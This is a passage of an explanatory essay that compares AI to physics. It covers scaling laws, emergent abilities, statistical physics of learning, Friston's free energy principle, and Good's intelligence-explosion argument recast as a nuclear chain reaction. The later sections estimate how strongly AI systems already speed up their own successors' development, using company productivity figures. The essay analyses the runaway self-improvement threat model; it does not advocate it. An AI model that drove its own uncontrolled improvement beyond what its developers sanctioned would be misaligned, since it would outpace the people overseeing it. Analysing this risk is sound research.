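N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of tokens in its training text. Each fraction is a power law, so multiplying N or D by ten always divides the corresponding fraction by the same factor. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain if N and D were unlimited, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly.

For Chinchilla, the model the team then trained, N was 70 billion and D was 1.4 trillion. The formula gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct token. Making both N and D ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computation, lowers the predicted loss to about 1.81, and raises the typical probability to about 16%.

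Forecasts of this kind can be very accurate. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Such a forecast is much better than a loose comparison between brains and computers because engineers can check it against the result.

The laws are still summaries of data, and unlike the law of gravity, they depend on how people train the models. Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that companies should spend most of any extra computation on larger networks. Hoffmann's team changed the training procedure and found that the networks and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted Hoffmann's data and got 1.82 for the loss that would remain, instead of 1.69. Ganguli thinks much more efficient scaling should be possible, for instance by choosing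 the training examples more carefully.

As with GPT-3's subtraction, researchers can't tell from a forecast of loss which tasks a model will be able to do. OpenAI could predict how often GPT-4 would solve some programming problems. But in another test, models had to judge whether a gamble had been wise given the odds at the time, regardless of whether the gambler had since won or lost. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, yet GPT-4 did very well. No point on the loss curve corresponds to human-level intelligence either, since a person can run a laboratory despite being much worse than a language model at guessing the next token.

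### Emergent abilities and phase transitions

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to be missing from small language models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. They called these abilities emergent and compared their appearance to a phase transition, such as water freezing. If the comparison is right, a company might train a slightly larger model and get an ability that its smaller models showed no sign of.

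In a 1972 essay that Ganguli discusses, the physicist Philip Anderson used the idea of emergence differently, to describe properties that a collection has but its parts lack. For example, a glass of water has a wetness that no single molecule has. An ability can be emergent in this sense even if it develops gradually.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model has the same chance of getting each one right. If the scorer accepts only a perfect answer, the model has to get all ten right:

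| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a long answer counts only if every token is right, raising a model's accuracy per token from 50% to 80% looks like very little progress, while raising it from 80% to 99% looks like a breakthrough. Schaeffer's team gave multiplication and addition problems to models from the GPT-3 family, and the number of perfect answers jumped sharply as the models got larger. When the team scored the same answers by the number of token changes needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. With larger sets of questions, even the smaller models did better than chance.

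They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required a perfect answer, and the other gave credit only when the model ranked the right option first. The team could also make image-processing networks seem to develop sudden abilities by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

This shows that a jump in a test score needn't reflect a sudden change inside a model. But for many purposes, the relevant score is the harsh one that gives no credit for partly correct answers. If one of the ten digits in an account number is wrong, a bank transfer can go to the wrong account. So even if a machine's error rate has fallen smoothly for years, people may still be surprised by when it becomes able to do a job.

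Scoring also may not explain all of a jump. GPT-3's accuracy in subtraction, for example, jumped from 9.2% to 94.2%. If each answer had three digits and each model got its digits right independently, the accuracy per digit would have risen from about 45% to 98%, which is a smaller increase but still a large one.

Later work found changes that don't disappear with a different score. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tests, including school mathematics, the models stayed near chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scores. Researchers at Anthropic had already seen an abrupt change during training, when small language models developed circuits that find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what came after it. The models' loss dropped noticeably at the same time, and because loss is a smooth measure,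 the scoring can't have produced that drop.

Rosie Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that chance also affects whether a network learns an ability. They trained copies of a network that differed only in their random starting points. Near the size at which an ability appeared, some copies learned it well and others hardly at all. Someone who trains only one model of each size could mistake this random variation for a threshold.

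For some very simple networks, physicists have calculated true phase transitions in learning. In one example, a single unit with N weights, each either +1 or −1, learns the hidden weights of another unit of the same kind from examples of its outputs. When N is very large, the error of its best estimate falls gradually until there are about 1.245 examples per weight, then drops abruptly to zero. A unit with 1,000 weights would need roughly 1,245 examples.

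The debate in 2026 is therefore narrower than it was in 2023. Schaeffer's criticism applies to many of the original examples, but some networks do change abruptly. Researchers still have no general way to predict, before they train a large model, when a particular ability will appear, and the comparison with freezing doesn't help. Physicists can predict when water will freeze because they know to measure its temperature and that the transition is at 0°C. For most abilities of language models, nobody knows which quantity to measure or at what value the ability will appear.

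### A statistical physics of learning

Physicists can predict the air pressure in a room without tracking every molecule. They explain why pressure rises with temperature by the average behaviour of a huge number of molecules, not by the path of each one. Roberts, in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, hopes to understand neural networks in the same way. A network's code describes how it calculates each answer, but doesn't explain why it gives that answer rather than another.

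To describe real gases, physicists start with an ideal gas, whose molecules don't affect one another, and then add corrections. The theory that Roberts developed with Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin similarly starts with an ideal network, whose layers are infinitely wide. Before training, its outputs follow a simple bell-shaped distribution. The corrections grow with the ratio of depth to width, so a network with 10 layers of 1,000 units is much closer to the ideal than one with 100 layers of 100 units. The corrections are important because, in the usual form of the ideal case, training hardly changes the patterns that the inner layers detect, and learning those patterns is much of what makes real networks useful.

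Roberts admits that the comparison with a gas is "just an analogy", and he separates it from the physical laws that apply to computers themselves. For example, about 10³⁷ graphics chips collected in one place would collapse into a black hole under their own gravity. Based on the size and weight he gives for a server, the chips would form a ball stretching from the sun to the asteroid belt. The law is certain, but the limit it sets is far too high to affect plans for AGI.

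Ganguli uses physics to explain why training doesn't usually get stuck. Training is like a ball rolling downhill towards lower error. The ball can get trapped in a high valley, but only if the ground rises in every direction. Suppose each direction is independently as likely to go up as down. With two directions, the chance that both go up is 1 in 4. With 100, it is about 1 in 10³⁰, and large networks have billions. Directions in a real network aren't independent, so this isn't a proof. Ganguli says only that the idea "may play a key role", and adds that true valleys tend to lie near the bottom, where the error is already low.

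The programme has recently produced more specific predictions. In 2025 Mason Kamb and Ganguli studied diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures. A model that learned its task perfectly would only reproduce its training pictures. Kamb and Ganguli showed mathematically that a network can't do this if it looks at small patches and treats every part of a picture in the same way. It should build new pictures by combining patches from different training pictures. Their equations predicted the pictures produced by simple trained networks, accounting for about 95% of the variation between pixels in a typical case. The figure fell to about 77% for a network that could also relate distant parts of the picture, which the theory assumes a network can't do.

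Ganguli also worked with Francesco Cagnetta, Allan Raventós and Matthieu Wyart on a theory of how fast loss should fall as the amount of text grows. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Words that are further apart in a text have weaker statistical links. Suppose the strength of the link at a distance of n words falls as n^(−β).
2. With D words of training text, random noise hides any link weaker than about 1/√D. The model can therefore learn links up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)).
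3. Suppose that the extra loss from ignoring everything more than n words back falls as n^(−γ).
4. So the extra loss should fall as D^(−γ/(2β)).

If β were 1 and γ were 0.5, ten times as much text would reduce the extra loss by 44%. Researchers can measure β and γ from the text alone, before training anything. The team reports a good match with small language models that it trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. Because the theory predicts a trend before anyone has measured it, it could have been proved wrong, whereas Hoffmann's formula could only describe a trend that researchers had already seen. The theory hasn't yet passed the same test for the largest models, and it doesn't predict particular abilities.

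Physics also has a well-understood case in which the material makes no difference. As a liquid approaches the temperature at which it becomes indistinguishable from its vapour, the difference between their densities shrinks in proportion to about the 0.33 power of the remaining temperature gap. The magnetism of certain magnets follows the same power law, although magnets and liquids have almost nothing else in common. Physicists call this universality, a separate concept from the universality of a computer that can run any program.

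People who think silicon is enough for intelligence could hope that intelligence is like a critical exponent, which depends only on a few broad features of a system. But other properties, such as the critical temperature, depend on the material and differ greatly between water and carbon dioxide. Physicists can calculate which properties depend on the material, but nobody can yet do the same for the abilities of a brain.

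Ganguli thinks engineers should pay more attention to materials. A digital computer adds two numbers with a circuit of many transistors, while a neuron adds voltages directly, because voltages naturally sum. He expects hardware that uses such shortcuts to save enormous amounts of energy. This is an argument for more energy-efficient hardware, and it gives no reason to think that the slower digital method produces wrong answers.

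### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is a much more ambitious attempt to describe minds with physics. It starts from the fact that a living thing stays within a narrow range of conditions. A fish has to stay in water, for instance, so finding itself on land would be very surprising in a statistical sense. Friston argues that anything that persists in this way behaves as though it were minimising a quantity called variational free energy:

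F = −ln p(o) + D.

Here p(o) is the probability that the organism's model of the world assigns to what it senses, so −ln p(o) is large when the sensation is surprising. D is never negative, and measures how far the organism's beliefs about the cause of the sensation are from the best ones it could infer.

Suppose you hear tapping on a window. Beforehand, you thought rain and wind were equally likely, and that rain would cause such a sound 80% of the time and wind 20%. The sound then had a probability of 50%, so its surprise, −ln 0.5, is 0.69. If you still think rain and wind are equally likely after hearing it, D is 0.22 and F is about 0.92. If you raise your probability of rain to 80%, as you should, D becomes zero and F falls to 0.69. You can reduce F further only by acting so that your sensations become less surprising. On Friston's account, perception and action are both ways of reducing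 F.

The name comes from thermodynamics, where free energy has a formula of the same form. But like Hopfield's energy, F isn't measured in joules, and a brain with a low F could still use a lot of power.

Critics complain that the free energy principle can't be tested. Friston has largely accepted this, and compares the principle to one in mechanics that nobody tries to refute in itself. But people can test particular models built with it. In 2023 Takuya Isomura, Friston and colleagues gave cultures of rat neurons electrical signals that mixed two hidden sources, and the neurons learned to respond to one source or the other. A model based on the principle and fitted to the early part of the experiment predicted how the responses would change later. The DishBrain team also had the principle in mind when it expected its neurons to avoid unpredictable pulses.

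These are real tests, but a failure would only have shown that the chosen model was wrong, so it is hard to count passing them as strong evidence for the principle. Other critics argue that some of the conditions the mathematics requires are uncommon even in simple physical systems.

Friston's defenders can reasonably answer that a general framework is useful if it helps people invent good models. But its generality is a drawback when the question is what AGI needs. If the free energy principle applies to everything that keeps itself within limits, it applies to both bacteria and mathematicians, so it can't by itself identify what mathematicians have that bacteria lack.

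## Whether intelligence could grow like a chain reaction

Hopfield's magnets and the scaling laws describe networks that people have designed and trained. The comparison with a chain reaction concerns what happens when AI systems start to design their successors. If each generation of AI helped to build a much better one, a machine as intricate as a brain might arrive quickly even if it were too hard for people to design. The comparison is therefore relevant to the claim that AGI will be as difficult to design as an organism.

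### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good worked with Turing on early computers. Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching a baby's level would cost many times more, but a little extra money would then buy a baby Newton. People could teach this machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He put the argument more generally in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*:

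1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

The argument assumes a machine that already surpasses people, so it doesn't show that anyone can build one. Its last step also doesn't follow, because every machine could design a better one without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale and designs a successor that scores 150, but each later improvement is half the size of the one before. The scores then go 175, 187.5, 193.75 and so on, and never reach 200.

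David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good didn't argue for this, and whether it is true depends on how AI research works.

### Fermi's pile

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the problem with the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The team stacked uranium and graphite bricks into a pile. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other uranium atoms. The important number is k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes.

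If k is below 1, one fission started from outside leads to 1 + k + k² + … fissions in total, which adds up to 1/(1 − k):

| k | What follows from one fission |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 fissions in total |
| 0.9 | 10 in total |
| 0.99 | 100 in total |
| 1 | The reaction continues at the same level |
| Above 1 | The reaction grows until something stops it |

Fermi's team slowly pulled out a rod that absorbed neutrons until k reached 1.0006. The reaction then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a roughly 16,000-fold increase, before they shut it down. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without these late neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If all the neutrons had come out immediately, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

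Turing (1950) had already compared minds to atomic piles. He thought that most people's minds are "subcritical", because an idea put to them produces less than one idea in reply on average, while a few people develop it into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical", but admitted that this was not a convincing argument, only a recitation "tending to produce belief". Yudkowsky likewise says that he isn't arguing by analogy. The comparison still helps to separate two claims that people often confuse. If AI helps with AI research, k is above 0, but an explosion requires k to be above 1.

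### What k would mean for AI research

For AI research, k could be the further percentage improvement in algorithms that a 1% improvement eventually causes by making AI systems better researchers. If k is 0.5, a 1% improvement leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total approaching 2%.

At the low power Fermi used, the arrangement of the bricks set k, and the number of neutrons hardly affected it. In AI research, growth in intelligence can itself change k. For example, ideas may get harder to find. In the case Yudkowsky calls the "intelligence fizzle", the return on thinking grows only with the logarithm of the amount of thinking. If 1,000 units of thinking yield a return of 3 (using logarithms to base 10), reinvesting that return raises it only to about 3.001, and further rounds add almost nothing.

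But k could also rise. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, imagines an unknown process raising Fermi's k from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the reaction grew, too fast for anyone to respond. Something similar happened in the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954. The designers had thought lithium-7 was inert, but it added to the reaction, and the bomb exploded with about two and a half times the force they expected. An AI system that became good at a new part of research might raise k in the same way.

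The need for experiments could keep k low. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) imagined an artificial Einstein who thought a thousand times faster than the real one and, given the physics known in 1904, would discover special relativity within hours. The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that science would not go a thousand times faster, because particle accelerators and clinical trials would not produce data any faster. If thinking takes half of a project's time, speeding it up a thousandfold makes the whole project only about twice as fast, and if thinking takes 90%, about ten times as fast.

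AI researchers don't have to wait for patients to recover, as medical researchers do, but the supply of chips limits their experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used only 10% of its research computation in 2024 for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but its findings are inconclusive.

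Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a deliberately extreme example of a shortage. Suppose an AI system's capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of computation used in training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 20 achieves nothing. Better algorithms would then help only until they needed more computation than the company had.

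AI progress has a rough counterpart to the difference between prompt and late neutrons. An AI company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, but may take years to turn higher revenue into new chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model, the effects of these routes add up. If better algorithms alone gave a k below 1 and the money from selling AI raised the total above 1, progress would accelerate only as fast as companies could build data centres and chip factories.

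The comparison fails when k is above 1. If k is fixed, the reaction in a pile keeps doubling at regular intervals. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress speeds up, so each doubling takes less time than the last, even with the same number of human researchers and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It could still be brief, because k might fall below 1 again once the easy improvements were gone.

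### Limits that may be far away

Kelly argues against an intelligence explosion by comparing intelligence to finite quantities such as temperature. In The Technium, he also asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. Even if intelligence is finite, the comparison doesn't establish where the maximum is. The speed of light, for example, is finite, but it is about 24 million times the top speed of the fastest sprinter.

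There are also reasons to doubt that human intelligence is near the limit. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson points out, much as Kokotajlo does, that birth and a shortage of energy restricted the size of the human brain, and that evolution didn't select people for their ability to do algebraic number theory. None of these restrictions applies to a data centre. This explains why evolution might have stopped well short of the limit, though it doesn't show that much greater intelligence is possible.

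The black-hole limit that Roberts calculated, about 10³⁷ chips, is an actual upper bound. The volume of a ball of N identical servers is proportional to N, so its radius is proportional to N^(1/3). The radius within which that much matter would collapse into a black hole is proportional to N. This second radius grows faster, so adding servers must eventually produce a black hole.

Each of the chips in Roberts's example does roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's central figure for a brain. The limit therefore allows a machine that does about as much arithmetic per second as 10³⁷ brains. Roberts uses the limit to argue against people who imagine AI as an all-powerful god.

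The calculation does support his claim that exponential growth has to end. Ten million chips would reach the limit after about 100 doublings, which would take less than 60 years at one doubling every seven months. Money would run out much sooner. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so the cost of a $1 billion computer can grow tenfold only five times before it exceeds that.

Kelly also expects a "Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion". In the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, most major groups of animals appeared in the fossil record within a few tens of millions of years. He predicts a similar variety of minds, with none better than people at everything. He may be right, but such variety is compatible with a chain reaction. For k to exceed 1, AI systems only have to get better at AI research, and they could do that while remaining bad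 at other tasks, such as laundry. Kelly's list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still.

Cunningham and colleagues think narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. Programming and mathematics are easier to improve automatically because a computer can check the results. Other abilities might depend on data that a faster researcher could not easily get. A chain reaction in AI research could therefore produce systems that are superb at programming but are not AGI.

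### Why perpetual motion is a poor comparison

Pinker told Aaronson that being able to define "superintelligence" doesn't make it physically possible, any more than it does for "miracle" or "perpetual motion machine". He is right about that, but his comparison, like Landgrebe and Smith's, is weak because nobody has found a law of intelligence comparable to the conservation of energy. The Landauer limit doesn't cap intelligence at the human level either. Aaronson sees no reason in physics or logic why superintelligence could not exist, and regards the question as one of technology and biology.

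Pinker's better comparison is with the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s. These broke no law of physics, but they would have been very hard to make and hardly worth having. Superintelligence might also turn out not to be worth what it takes to build, but people can examine that claim without deciding whether intelligence is like energy or temperature. Pinker also thinks it is a mistake to treat intelligence as one substance that comes in larger and smaller amounts. This is a fair criticism of Good's argument, but k requires only a measure of how much AI research gets done.

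### Measuring the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough estimate of this feedback, using Epoch's index of AI capabilities. It has three steps:

1. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. They infer this from how scores have risen with training computation.
2. Each extra point makes AI research u% more productive. This is the number they know least about.
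3. A 1% increase in research effort eventually improves algorithms by about 1%. They infer this from estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year.

Multiplying these together gives

k = 0.065 × u × 1,

which reaches 1 when u is about 15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. To cross the threshold, that single upgrade would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

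They estimate that u is 9. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to compound growth of about 9% per point. With these figures, k is about 0.6, so a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a total improvement of about 2.5%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

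They warn that the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had actually slowed them down. But some reasonable changes to the assumptions would raise k instead of lowering it:

| Assumption | Research gain per point | k |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold gain, spread evenly over 16 points | 9% | About 0.6 |
| Twofold gain, spread evenly | 4% | About 0.3 |
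| Fourfold gain for staff, who make up a third of research inputs | 3% | About 0.2 |
| Fourfold gain, all from the last 8 points | 19% | Above 1 |
| Fourfold gain, spread evenly, with algorithms improving tenfold a year | 9% | Above 1 |

Only the top row is Cunningham and colleagues' own calculation. The third row matters because a faster engineer may still have to wait for experiments. The fourth matters because an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and coding agents became much more useful during that period. The last row uses a higher estimate of algorithmic progress that they cite but don't use, which roughly doubles the return on research. Research effort may also have grown faster recently, which would bring k back down. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation spent on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

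The calculation is too uncertain to show whether the true value is above or below 1. In a note about the paper, two of its authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR (2026) published the note, but it doesn't necessarily represent the organisation's view.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is already speeding up the company's work but can't yet design its own successor without people. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This is weak evidence about k, because more code isn't necessarily better code. A comparison of choices about the next step in research is more relevant. Claude Mythos Preview's choices beat human researchers' 64% of the time in April 2026, compared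 with 50% for Claude models from 2025. This is a gain in the kind of judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked, though choosing a next step is easier than directing a whole project.

Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress due to AI. In Cunningham and colleagues' simple model, a lasting k of 0.5 would eventually double the pace of algorithmic progress, and 0.6 would make it 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic's result suggests that k has been below 0.5, or that it rose too recently to have had its full effect. Epoch's index doesn't show a recent acceleration either. With GPT-6 Astra, it kept rising at about the previous year's pace.

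### Data that could replace the analogy

AI companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing figures they already have. Outsiders know little about how much computation companies have used to train models since 2024, so they can't tell how much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. They also don't know how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues ask for both sets of figures, along with direct measures such as the share of technical advances that AI produced.

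The most useful new evidence would show how much research productivity rises when the AI gets better. A company could randomly give some teams a new model and others the previous one, then compare how much each team improved an AI system with the same computing budget. Comparing how many lines of code they wrote wouldn't be enough. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether k was rising.

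A company could test whether chips are the bottleneck by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper alternative, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. If doubling the number of researchers would barely help without more chips, adding AI researchers probably wouldn't help much either.
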